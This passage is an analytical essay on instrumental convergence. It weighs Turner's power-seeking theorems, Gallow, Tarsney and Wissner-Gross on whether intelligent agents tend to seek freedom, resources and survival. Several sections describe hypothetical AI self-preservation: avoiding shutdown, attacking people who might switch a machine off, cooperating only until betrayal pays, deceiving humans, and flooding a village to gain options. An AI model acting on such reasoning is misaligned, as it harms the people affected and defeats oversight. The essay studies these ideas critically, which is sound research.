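An agent can lock a gate between itself and a neighbour. With the gate locked, the agent can reach eight places and the neighbour two. With it open, each can reach six. If freedom is measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable places, the agent has 3 bits with the gate locked and about 2.58 with it open, so it locks the gate if it values its own freedom. Their combined freedom is 4 bits with the gate locked and about 5.17 with it open, so an agent that values combined freedom leaves it open. One reader of Taylor's post proposed building an AI whose final goals would be the states that leave humans and other agents the widest range of achievable goals. That AI and one that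 maximises its own freedom would both have "future freedom" as their goal, but they would affect the people around them very differently.

The choice of variables also matters, as in the corridor example, where the agent's sensor detected only a light. Another reader of Taylor's post noted that two agents may control the same number of features of the world without controlling the same ones, and suggested that the overlap grows as agents become more capable. In a world of 100 switches, two agents that control ten each may have none in common, while two that control ninety each must share at least eighty. The choice of variables may therefore matter less for very powerful agents, though two agents that control the same switch can still want it in different positions.

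One must also choose how far ahead to count options. A hungry farmer has more options over the next day after eating the seed corn, but more over the next year after planting it. Simply looking as far ahead as possible doesn't avoid the choice. Taylor warns that a maximally patient agent might waste its resources on unlikely schemes to avert the heat death of the universe.

### Two better replies

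A defender can object that this argument treats the definition as a mere choice of words, when some definitions report discoveries. Chemists who said that water is H₂O had found the structure that explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does. A clear, drinkable liquid with a different structure would not be water, and it would behave differently in the laboratory. Perhaps future freedom is the underlying structure of intelligence in the same way, and the paperclip maximiser only looks intelligent.

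This is a respectable position, and it can be tested. Fool's gold differs from gold in density and in its reaction to acids. For the comparison to work, a system that ultimately wants paperclips would have to plan or predict worse than one that ultimately wants freedom. The argument from definition gives no evidence of this, and Arbital's comparison between paid and unpaid paperclip makers suggests that both systems could plan and predict equally well.

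Intelligence may also have no single hidden structure. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that general intelligence is not a unified capacity, and predicts that AI systems will combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make. A defender of a single structure could reply that untidy behaviour sometimes has a simple cause. But path entropy, empowerment and maximum occupancy already imply different ways to balance a pole, so the defender would also need to say which of them is the underlying nature of intelligence, as H₂O is of water.

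The other reply is about what the word "goal" means. If an agent spends a million years gathering energy and keeping its options open, and all its successes depend on this, it seems pedantic to insist that its real goal is something else. Gathering energy also seems to pass Armstrong's rough test for a goal, since a capable paperclip maximiser would soon acquire a power station wherever you put it.

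This reply is strongest for agents that don't store their final goals separately. The brain of Taylor's mouse, for example, may represent the value of food and the value of a clear escape route without recording which one the mouse wants for the sake of the other. For a mind like that, "it values having an escape route" may be as good a description as any.

Still, one can often tell the two kinds of goal apart without waiting a million years. Suppose someone offers the agent more paperclips than it could ever have made, in return for permanently giving up all its energy and factories. If it trusts the offer, a paperclip maximiser will accept, while an agent that values its freedom for its own sake will refuse. The defender may say that nobody will ever be able to make such an offer, and this is probably true for a long time to come. But the defender is then claiming only that the final goal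 makes little practical difference during the period that interests us, which is compatible with the agent having any final goal at all.

### Predicting an agent without knowing its final goal

That claim is worth stating properly, because it is the strongest version of the argument. Among capable agents that live in one world, and over a limited horizon, an observer can predict much of what an agent will do without knowing its final goal. If B is some broad kind of behaviour, such as gathering energy, G is the final goal and τ is the horizon, then for most goals

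P(B | G, this world, before τ) ≈ P(B | this world, before τ)

Bostrom would accept something like this, since he paired the orthogonality thesis with a second thesis about convergent instrumental goals. The reference article *Instrumental convergence* makes the idea more precise by dividing an agent's possible policies into those that transport matter and energy efficiently and those that don't. Efficient transport counts as convergent if, given what we believe about our universe, the best findable policies for at least 90% of utility functions seem to be efficient ones. The 90% figure is intuitive, and it depends on how one counts utility functions. Taylor's comparison with Bertrand's paradox showed that this counting is a real difficulty.

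The prediction also covers only broad kinds of behaviour. An observer might expect a superintelligence to move energy efficiently, perhaps through superconducting cables, but not know what it will build or where. Knowing the goal doesn't remove this uncertainty. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster knows the grandmaster wants to win and can be confident of losing, but can't predict the grandmaster's moves.

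This version gives up line 3. It lets the final goal be as arbitrary as Bostrom supposed and constrains only how the agent pursues it. It also fits badly with Insurrealist's proposal. Suppose an observer thinks a machine is equally likely to want paperclips or staples, and that with either goal it would have a 99% chance of spending its first thousand years gathering energy. After watching it do so for a thousand years, the observer still thinks the two goals are equally likely. The better the repaired argument works, the less anyone can infer about an agent's final goal from its behaviour.

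The repaired argument needs both of its qualifications. The first is shared causal embedding, the condition that the agents are physical parts of one world, subject to the same laws and able to affect each other. An observer can safely predict that an agent will gather energy only where energy is useful and limited, and an agent in a world with different laws might have no use for it. The second is the horizon, τ. If τ extends to the moment when the paperclip maximiser starts melting down its factories, the observer can no longer predict its behaviour without knowing its final goal.

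## What follows when agents share one world

Most mathematical models of an ideal agent put the agent outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain what this leaves out by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so nothing in the game can injure him or change how he thinks. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and her body and mind are made of the same material as everything else in it.

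Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and AIXI is their main example. They contrast him with Emmy because nobody has a good theory of how an agent like her should reason, but the contrast also matters for predicting what agents will pursue. Someone could connect Alexei to any game, including one where coins buy extra lives or one where touching a coin ends the game. If we know only that he plays well, we can't say whether he will collect coins.

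Emmy can't create energy from nothing, and other agents may use up the energy she was counting on. They can also damage or rewrite her, because she is made of ordinary physical parts. Whatever she wants, she will usually have to stay in working order until she gets it. Another agent in the same world may want something completely different, but it faces the same physical laws and shortages, so many of the same things will be useful to it.

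Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology could use space, time, matter and free energy to further almost any goal, including some that sound modest. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to defend the planet and to work out better ways of running it. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep building instruments to check the count, since each check would make success slightly more certain. But this assumes that the agent has nothing better to do and that gathering resources takes little effort. Without the right technology, Bostrom says, an agent may often find it not worth the effort.

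### Common means, different ends

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a single final outcome, A. The second leads to a room where the agent can pick B, C or D. The agent's utilities for the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility.

Each outcome then has the same chance of being the agent's favourite. Since three of the four are behind the second door,

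P(second door) = 3/4

P(A) = P(B) = P(C) = P(D) = 1/4

Out of 1,000 such agents, about 750 will go through the second door and then split three ways. These agents share a means, which is getting into the room, but an observer who saw only the first step might think that most of them wanted the same thing. Seeing an agent take the second door rules out A and raises the probability of each of the other three goals from 1/4 to 1/3, but leaves those three equally likely.

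The effect grows with the number of outcomes. If the second door led to 99 of 100 outcomes, 99% of agents would take it, yet their final goals would be more varied than before, with each outcome having a 1% chance of being a given agent's goal.

The example assumes that going through a door does not itself reduce an agent's utility. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and going through the second door reduces utility by 0.25, the share of agents that take it falls from 75% to just over 50%. If the reduction is 0.5, the share falls to about 27%. The result also depends on how we count outcomes. If we split A into ten versions that differ only in the colour of the wallpaper, and give each version its own independent utility, the first door leads to ten of the 13 outcomes and about 77% of agents will choose it, though agents that hardly care about wallpaper would choose much as before.

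### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a much more general version of the two-door result. Its agent moves between a finite number of states, each with some reward, and follows the best possible policy. The paper defines a state's power as how well such an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to a second state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

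Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking any reward function and considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the four outcomes behind the doors have utilities of 1, 5, 6 and 20. There are 24 ways to assign these numbers to the outcomes, and in 18 of them the 20 is behind the second door. With any four different numbers, the largest is behind the second door in 18 of the 24 assignments, so this version doesn't need the utilities to be independent draws.

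The main theorem concerns agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Agents that discount the future or face a deadline may behave differently. For most reward functions, in this sense of "most", these average-reward agents do best by heading for larger sets of final states. Shutdown is usually a single state the agent can never leave, so avoiding it is best under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give the example of a Pac-Man player who will die at once by going left, but can reach thousands of final states by going elsewhere. Staying alive is best under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring system.

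However, shutdown looks unattractive because the model represents it as one state and life as many, which has little to do with death itself. The same theorem implies that an agent will tend not to settle permanently on any particular spot on the floor, because that spot is also one final state among many.

The proof covers finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and only optimal policies, though trained systems rarely act optimally. It also gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, whereas designers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues accept this, but say designers may find it hard to choose rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. They conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

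J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and grants for the sake of argument that her desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Sia may care about anything, including which actions she takes to reach an outcome, and the value she gives to each possible world is independent of the value she gives to every other. Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision.

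This is consistent with the two-door example. The complete plan "second door, then B" has an even chance of being better than "first door, then A", but the second door is the more likely choice because three of the four plans begin with it. Gallow finds the same bias in a game that offers Sia a different prize each day and ends when she takes one. Nearly all the possible plans involve waiting on the first day, so she will probably wait.

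But Gallow denies that a bias towards having more choices is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so, other things being equal, she is much more likely to play.

This depends heavily on the assumption that her values are independent. To Sia, being safe after three rounds of roulette and being safe without playing are as different as any two outcomes can be. A paperclip maximiser would see the rounds as pointless risks, because it would value both outcomes by the paperclips they led to. In a discussion of a draft, Gallow replied that anyone who objects to this way of assigning probabilities to desires should say which alternative to use. This is a fair demand, because a random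 goal is hard to define.

Gallow finds two other biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act leads to one certain outcome, its value to Sia could be very high or very low, whereas a gamble averages over several outcomes and is more likely to end up in the middle. When her values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the spread of an act's possible values is proportional to

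√(Σ P(outcome)²)

This is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for a coin toss between two outcomes. Among three or more acts, those with a wider spread are more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst. Sia might leave more to chance by improving her own mind, because she can't be sure what she would choose afterwards. One bias may therefore favor an act that offers more choices later while the other disfavors it, and Gallow doesn't know which is stronger.

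The remaining bias is towards Sia keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she will take the first prize. She might care about the change itself, so taking the first prize with changed desires is a different outcome from taking it with her original ones. That makes three outcomes, two of which require her to keep her desires. If the values she assigns to the outcomes are independent, she will keep her desires two times out of three. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

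Agents won't necessarily pursue a resource, even when it would clearly be useful. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with many projects, but most people don't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent succeed from the claim that agents are likely to seek it. An act can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be very unlikely. Gallow expects people asked for a number between one and a billion to say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

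In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited form of convergence without assuming that values are independent. Tarsney considers a random agent that maximises expected utility. The agent is not indifferent between all outcomes but could otherwise have any utility function, and its utilities are as likely to be arranged one way as any other. Its power is measured by the range of lotteries (sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes) it can bring about.

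If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Survival comes close to meeting this condition, because an agent that stays alive could do nothing and so bring about roughly what would have happened if it had died. Extra energy or money may also meet it if they make the agent better at achieving anything it might want.

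Real choices rarely work out so neatly, because most of them close some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent has two options:

- Rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others.
- Raise any one outcome to a 1/2 chance, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

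An agent that is easy to please might give three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. Its expected utility is 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second, so it takes the first. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 from the first option and 1/2 from the second, so it takes the second. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which option most agents would prefer.

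Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have no reason to prefer any other position, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence may help us predict the behavior of a superhuman AI with a good chance of gaining that much control, but may help little with an agent that has equally powerful rivals. Seeking power is risky for such an agent and might mean giving up, say, a quiet private life.

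These results support the repaired argument for some broad kinds of behaviour in some environments, but they do not support the claim that every intelligent agent ultimately wants freedom of action.

### When every agent wants more options

Even if every intelligent agent's final goal were to maximise its own options, these agents would not all want the same thing.

Imagine two of them in a world with ten batteries, where each battery doubles the number of places its owner can reach. If we measure options in bits, an agent has one bit for each battery it owns. Their utility functions are

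U₁ = batteries owned by agent 1

U₂ = batteries owned by agent 2

Each agent would most like to own all ten. Both could describe their goal as "maximise my options", but "my" refers to a different agent each time, so their final goals differ.

Two paperclip maximisers would have much less to fight about. If one were better at making paperclips, the other would hand over its batteries, because it wouldn't care which of them made the paperclips. Whether a shared goal unites or divides agents can therefore depend on whether each agent applies it to itself, rather than on how strange or sensible the goal is. If intelligence were defined so that every agent aimed to maximise its own options, each agent would have a different final goal.

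Power doesn't always set agents against each other. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, each willing to accept any toppings that anyone suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person would have the power to get a particular pizza only if the others couldn't prevent it. The two agents with batteries are in that position, though they might still agree to take five each if a fight would destroy most of the batteries. Agents might also change their goals to make such a bargain credible.

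Some experiments suggest that agents often compete even when their final goals are not opposed. Edouard Harris studied pairs of simulated agents on a small grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. When their final goals were independent, their instrumental goals conflicted by default. Harris considers the set-up a useful model of the limiting case, but not of the transition towards it.

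Bostrom also says that rivals complicate his predictions. If other agents have already taken all the resources within reach, a latecomer may have nothing left to colonise. Even an agent that suspects powerful rivals exist may have strategic reasons to behave differently, in ways that he says nobody yet fully understands.

### Would freedom-seeking machines avoid destruction?

Wissner-Gross is much more optimistic in an essay for Edge, *Engines Of Freedom*. He argues that destructive behaviour would be highly unintelligent, because destructive acts "tend to be difficult to reverse and therefore reduce future freedom of action".

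Turner and colleagues' results suggest that an optimal agent crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, since it could break the vase later but could never restore a broken one. If waiting has no downside, an agent that wants to keep its options open has a good reason to put off anything irreversible.

But an irreversible act can also create new options. Suppose a machine has 16 options in a valley, four of which involve trading with a village there. If it builds a dam and floods the valley, it loses those four for good, but the electricity gives it 52 new ones. It now has 64 options, or 6 bits instead of 4, so a machine that maximises its own options will flood the village. The villagers lose most of their options, but these don't count towards the machine's total.

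The machine could have a similar reason to attack people who might switch it off. Being switched off may also be hard to reverse, so the machine can lose options by waiting. But Gallow points out that a future without humans might involve fewer choices, because other agents who think and plan tend to force more decisions. Whether an option-seeking machine would spare people therefore depends on its situation, and Wissner-Gross's general point about irreversibility can't settle it.

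He also expects freedom-seeking machines to have great empathy for humans, because understanding our feelings would help them with goals that require our cooperation. The same understanding would also help them deceive us. Bostrom warns against relying on such good behaviour. A machine that cooperates only because cooperation is useful will stop when it expects to do better by other means, and its behaviour could then take "a sinister turn".

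Wissner-Gross's example of financial trading doesn't fit well with his optimism. He says wealth is arguably a measure of freedom, and that markets tend to move wealth from less intelligent traders to more intelligent ones. If so, the most intelligent traders gain freedom partly by taking it from others. He sees the risk of an "intelligence divide" and suggests addressing it with progressive taxes on intelligence.

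As a precaution, he recommends that we consider designing machines to maximise humanity's future freedom instead of their own. Turner and colleagues cite earlier studies that lend this some support. In those studies, agents that increased a human's empowerment were helpful, and agents that reduced it behaved like adversaries. But the proposal assumes that designers can choose whose freedom an intelligent machine will value. This assumption is closer to Bostrom's view than to the idea that intelligence comes with its own goal.

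Wissner-Gross also argues that a machine that cares only about its own freedom has a reason to treat humans well. Doing so, he says, can increase the "posterior likelihood" that it lives in a universe where higher intelligences will treat it well. Unless those intelligences are watching, the machine's kindness won't influence them. It can only be evidence about them, and only if they tend to make decisions the way the machine does.

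Suppose the machine would put the chance that its superiors are kind at 60% if it learned that it had been kind to humans, and at 40% if it learned that it had been cruel. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, so the difference gives the machine a reason to be kind. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what an act would bring about, so the difference is irrelevant. The argument therefore works only if the machine has a particular theory of choice and particular beliefs about its superiors, and a desire for freedom doesn't give it either one.

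### Worlds that never touch

Agents could obey the same physical laws without being able to affect each other. Bostrom notes that the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant regions permanently out of each other's reach. Agents in two such regions would both find energy useful, but neither could take the other's, so they would have no reason to compete for it.

If their laws differed as well, they might not even seek the same resources. It could still be true in each world that agents with random goals tend to choose whatever leaves more outcomes within reach, but the choices that do this could be completely different. Suppose that in half of all worlds the second door leads to three outcomes and the first to one, while in the other half it is the other way round. For an observer who doesn't know which kind of world an agent lives in,

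P(second door) = 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2

The observer can no longer predict even the first step, just as we couldn't predict whether Alexei would collect coins.

Agents in separate worlds might still have one connection if they follow evidential decision theory. Bostrom suggests that such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal towards similar agents elsewhere, because its choice would be evidence that they had made the same choice. It could achieve the same result by acting as if it had that goal. Agents that can never affect each other would benefit from this only if they cared about what happens in each other's worlds. An agent that wants only to keep its own options open would gain nothing, because nobody in another world can give it more options.

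## How the planning horizon changes the result

If intelligence means keeping options open, changing the horizon τ can reverse the verdict on which of two acts is more intelligent.

Suppose an agent can move to state A or state B. A has four exits, each leading into a corridor with no further turnings. B has only one exit, but after that the agent has three choices at every step. The number of different paths open to it is:

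| Steps ahead (τ) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths from A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Paths from B | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 19,683 |

A always offers 4 paths, while B offers 3^(τ−1) over τ steps. Someone who counts paths one or two steps ahead will conclude that an intelligent agent goes to A, but counting three or more steps ahead will lead them to conclude that it goes to B. If all the paths are equally likely, path entropy gives the same ranking, because it is the logarithm of the number of paths.

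Discounting the future gradually, instead of cutting it off at τ, still requires choosing how much the future counts. In the maximum occupancy model, each step counts for γ times as much as the one before. If only the variety of the agent's own actions matters, A is worth ln 4 and B is worth ln 3 × γ/(1 − γ), so B is better when γ exceeds about 0.56. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that an agent should give almost no weight to a state with many actions if all of them lead to a place the agent can never leave. This holds when γ is high, but an agent with a γ of 0.3 would still tend to choose A.

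Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a similar reversal for power, meaning how well an agent could do from a state on average across many reward functions. Suppose B's branches end in nine final states, and rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 0, only the next state matters, so A has a power of 0.8 and B has 0.5. When γ is close to 1, only the final states matter, so A still has 0.8 but B has 0.9. Turner also proves that when γ is exactly 1, an agent that can stay where it is cannot expect any move to increase its power, so staying still counts as seeking power as much as any other action does.

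### What could set the horizon

Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that his kind of AI "does not require the explicit specification of a goal", but it still needs a value for the planning horizon, τ, which is one of the two free parameters in his formula. Wissner-Gross and Freer report that interesting behaviour arose in their four simulations when τ was longer than the time scale of the system's own movements. This suggests a minimum for τ, but not a particular value. A real agent has to deal with processes on many time scales, such as a pole that swings in about a second, a battery that runs down in hours and a building that lasts for decades.

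Wissner-Gross and Freer also describe τ as a measure of the agent's ability to anticipate the future, so one could set it at the farthest point the agent can predict. This is sensible, since foresight is surely part of intelligence. But predictions usually get worse gradually, so someone still has to decide how accurate a prediction must be to count.

Engineers can choose a planning horizon by seeing what works. *HaM-World* (2026) tests a system that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, using different horizons on four control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's usual 6 steps, and planning took more than three times as long. The planner in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) chooses its own horizon. It estimates how much each action would raise the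 chance of reaching a given goal at several horizons, then picks the action and horizon with the largest improvement. Both methods use a goal to choose the horizon, so they can't be used to derive the goal from the horizon.

A defender might prefer an unlimited horizon, but that doesn't always give the agent a best choice. It does in the first example, because B stays ahead of A forever after the third step. If we add a state C, which has a single exit for a million steps and then four choices at every step, it overtakes B after about 4.8 million steps, so the agent should prefer C. A state with five choices per step after a billion steps would be better still. If the world always contains another such state, the agent has no best choice and may wait forever for options it never uses.

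The actual universe may not allow this, because usable energy will probably run out. The defender could then set τ at the last moment when any agent can act. This is the least arbitrary finite horizon but also the least helpful to the argument, because it includes the time when agents finally use their resources for different ends.

### Why different goals can look alike for so long

Suppose a machine has one factory and 30 years to make as many paperclips as possible. Each year, every factory can either produce a tonne of paperclips or build another factory. The machine should spend at least the first 28 years building. It can then have 2²⁸ factories produce for two years, or double them once more and produce for one. Either way, it makes 2²⁹ tonnes, or about 537 million.

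A staple maximiser with the same choices would behave in the same way. For the first 28 years, an observer would see both machines building factories and have no evidence about which was the paperclip maximiser. The difference would be visible by year 30, when one machine would have made a huge number of paperclips and the other a huge number of staples.

The repaired argument works only if the agents plan far enough ahead for preparation to pay off and the observer stops watching before the preparation ends. If the two machines cared only about the current year's output, one would start making paperclips and the other staples on the first day. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about their theorems. When γ is 0, an agent cares only about the reward in the next state, and if rewards are independent and identically distributed, each of two neighbouring states is equally likely to have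 the higher one. In the example with two doors, such an agent would compare outcome A with the room itself, without considering what it could choose inside, so half of all agents would choose the second door instead of three-quarters.

Turner and colleagues mention an economic parallel called turnpike theory, which studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. The name comes from a comparison with road travel. Drivers going to different towns may all take the same motorway for most of the journey because it is fastest, then leave at different exits. Their shared route doesn't show that they value the motorway for its own sake.

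The long period of shared behaviour delays the difference between the two machines and makes it larger. With a three-year deadline, they would end up with only four tonnes of paperclips or staples each. After 30 years, the same difference in goals affects 537 million tonnes. Turner's thesis compares an agent that gains power to a consumer who earns money to spend it, and gives an example of a policy that maximises power-seeking in one state and minimises it in the next.

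The difference might never appear if an agent's horizon kept moving forward. Suppose the paperclip machine makes a new plan every year and counts only the paperclips it will make in the next three years. The best plan always starts with building factories, so the machine builds factories every year and never makes a paperclip. An observer could never distinguish it from a machine whose final goal is to build factories. A defender could say that the final goal really has become irrelevant here. But a designer who wanted paperclips would regard the moving horizon as a fault, because it prevents the machine from making any. An agent that can foresee its own later decisions could avoid the problem by committing to a date for starting production.

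### Patience as part of the goal

Taylor raises a different problem. An agent's utility function can include time preference, or how much more it values getting something soon. Two machines might both want paperclips, but one might care mainly about those made this week, while the other cares just as much about those made in a million years. On Taylor's measure of intelligence, the impatient machine scores badly because it neglects things like gathering energy, which take time to produce more paperclips.

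In the factory example without a deadline, suppose a tonne of paperclips next year is worth γ times as much as a tonne now. Producing every year from the start is worth 1/(1 − γ), and spending one year building first is worth 2γ/(1 − γ). The machine should therefore build only if γ is greater than 1/2. If γ is 0.4, it never builds a second factory, but if γ is 0.6, another year of building is always better, so it never starts making paperclips unless something stops the growth.

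*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) found the same kind of threshold in an experiment with an approximation of AIμ, a version of AIXI that starts with a correct model of its environment. The agent could take a small reward immediately at every step or follow a longer route to much larger ones. With a γ of 0.4 or less, it always took the immediate reward and collected a total reward of 792. With a γ of 0.6 or more, it found the best policy and collected 33,000. At 0.5, it switched erratically between the two.

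Whether the patient agent was more intelligent depends on what the score is meant to measure. Both agents used the same search method and knowledge of the environment. The impatient one took the rewards it cared about most, and its total looks poor only because late rewards count as much as early ones. The two could be equally intelligent under Bostrom's definition, which concerns skill at prediction and planning, but under Taylor's definition patience itself raises the score.

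If we accept Taylor's measure, time preference is an exception to the independence of intelligence and goals. It isn't one of the exceptions Armstrong sets aside, since an impatient goal can be short and need not refer to the agent's own mind. But we can infer little from this exception about what a patient agent will want, because one agent can want paperclips and another staples even if they are equally patient.

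Taylor's warning about the heat death of the universe shows that more patience isn't always better. Averting that state, in which no usable energy remains, might let an agent make paperclips for trillions of years longer, so even a tiny chance of success could outweigh everything it might make in the meantime. The agent would eagerly gather energy, then use it on schemes that almost certainly fail.

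A more capable agent also does not automatically become more patient. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that a self-modifying agent of the kind it describes will not choose to change its utility function or how it discounts the future. The agent judges such a change by its present preferences, and an impatient agent places very little value on the distant benefits of patience.

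### Scoring agents by survival without end

Computer scientists who build formal models of agents face the same problem. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers quote Hutter's remark that the "only significant arbitrariness" in AIXI is the choice of its lifespan. They try to remove this choice by scoring an agent on whether it avoids disaster forever.

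Their Gödel agent is the most adaptable agent in a given family, meaning the one with the smallest worst-case loss. An agent's loss in an environment is how far it falls short of the best score that any agent in the family achieves there. Suppose one specialist scores 10 in a desert and 0 in a forest, another scores 0 in the desert and 10 in the forest, and a generalist scores 7 and 6. Each specialist has a worst loss of 10. The generalist has losses of 3 and 4, so its worst loss is only 4 and it is the Gödel agent.

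These scores could measure anything, and they normally require a time limit. Zimmermann and colleagues propose using the probability that the agent never enters a forbidden state, which they call its liveness. Their example is a game in which an angel jumps around an infinite grid while a devil deletes one square per turn. The angel has no destination and wins if it can always make another move. An angel that can move only one square at a time will eventually lose, but one that can move two squares can survive forever with the right strategy.

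Their other example is an insurance company that receives a steady income and pays claims at random times. The company is ruined if its capital falls below zero. With starting capital of 1, income of 0.2 per unit of time, and an average claim of 0.2 every two units, the probability of eventual ruin is

0.5 × e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.04

so its liveness is about 96%. The company can survive indefinitely because its income is twice its average claims. Its capital tends to grow, which makes ruin less and less likely.

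Zimmermann and colleagues also simulate a company that can keep its capital in cash or invest it in German shares, using market data from 1990 to 2015. Cash did better at first but led to ruin in month 273, while the shares built up enough reserves for the company to survive all 302 months. A test of survival after 20 years would therefore have rated the two strategies equally, and a comparison of early capital would have favored cash.

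This is a good solution to the problem of choosing a time limit, but someone still has to choose which states count as disasters, and that choice can change the ranking. A paperclip maximiser that uses its last energy to make paperclips has failed if disaster means running out of energy, but may have succeeded if disaster means a universe without paperclips.

Liveness also fails to rank agents when none can survive forever. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction every year has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, but no chance of lasting forever. An agent with half that annual risk also has a liveness of zero, although it lasts twice as long on average. If the universe eventually makes all agency impossible, every agent has a liveness of zero, and comparing them requires a finite horizon again.

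Even where liveness works well, it doesn't determine how an agent spends its time. Two angels can avoid the devil forever while visiting completely different parts of the grid. Zimmermann and colleagues say that avoidance goals should complement positive goals, not replace them, and they don't claim that every agent should pursue survival.

### Does unlimited foresight require seeking power?

In *Alignment is not intelligent*, Lučiūnas argues that the nature of intelligence does constrain an agent's goals. An intelligence with no goal may acquire one later and can't know which, so, on this argument, it should prepare for as many goals as possible by gaining power. Lučiūnas says that an agent with a goal should do the same, because it can't be certain that its goal won't change.

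Claude objected that an intelligence might have a built-in limit on how far ahead it plans, and so never develop this interest in power. Lučiūnas replied that such an intelligence would be limited, which "still proves orthogonality thesis wrong". On this view, an intelligence can have any goal only if it is limited, because full intelligence can only seek power. Claude accepted the argument, although a chatbot's agreement is weak evidence that an argument is sound.

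The argument assumes that an agent now cares about satisfying whatever goal it will have later. A commenter questioned this with the example of a kind person who has a 1% risk of becoming a violent psychopath. Their present values would give them a reason to obstruct that possible future self, so they would avoid collecting information about people's weaknesses that a psychopath could use, and might warn others to be suspicious of them.

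Lučiūnas responded with a thought experiment about an agent that wants cups and knows it will want paperclips from New Year's Eve. All it can do is start a paperclip factory, which takes six hours to begin production. The commenter said that the agent wouldn't care when it started the factory, since the timing doesn't affect the number of cups. Lučiūnas found this implausible and reported that two chatbots had chosen 18:00 on 31 December.

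Suppose starting the factory before midnight destroys one cup. An agent that wants only cups won't start it, however well it can predict what it will want the next day, but an agent that also wants its later goals satisfied may. Both foresee the same future, so foresight can't explain the difference.

Lučiūnas maintains that it is more intelligent to judge outcomes by the future utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) considers an agent that can rewrite its own goals and judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The paper proves that this agent's best policy is to adopt a function that gives every possible outcome the maximum score of 1. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent discovers a command that does this and no longer needs to win. An agent that instead judges the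 future by its current utility function, and correctly predicts the effects of changing it, will make only changes that leave its behaviour equally good by its original standard.

The agent that rewrites its goals might then seek power to protect its new utility function, but Everitt and colleagues say it might equally not care whether anyone shuts it down. Lučiūnas could reply that his argument concerns goal changes the agent can't control. That would rule out the shortcut of rewriting its own goals, but the agent would still need a reason to care about its later goals.

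Suppose the agent does care. Lučiūnas says that preparing for every goal ensures good results in many more futures than pursuing the current one, but this comparison ignores how likely each future is. As in the choice between two roads, an agent that will probably keep its current goal may do better to prepare for that goal, even if another plan works in more futures.

Lučiūnas is right that keeping options open can be wise when it requires little sacrifice. His examples include accepting free checked baggage and picking up a small, mysterious object that might turn out to be useful. But the people in these examples already have aims, such as comfort and safety, and are unsure what will serve them. A commenter who writes as Gerardus Mercator accepts that anything intelligent can probably be described as having a goal, but sees no logical step from that to a goal of maximum power. In the discussion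 of *Orthogonality thesis is wrong*, another reader offers "use minimum resources" as a goal that doesn't lead to seeking power.

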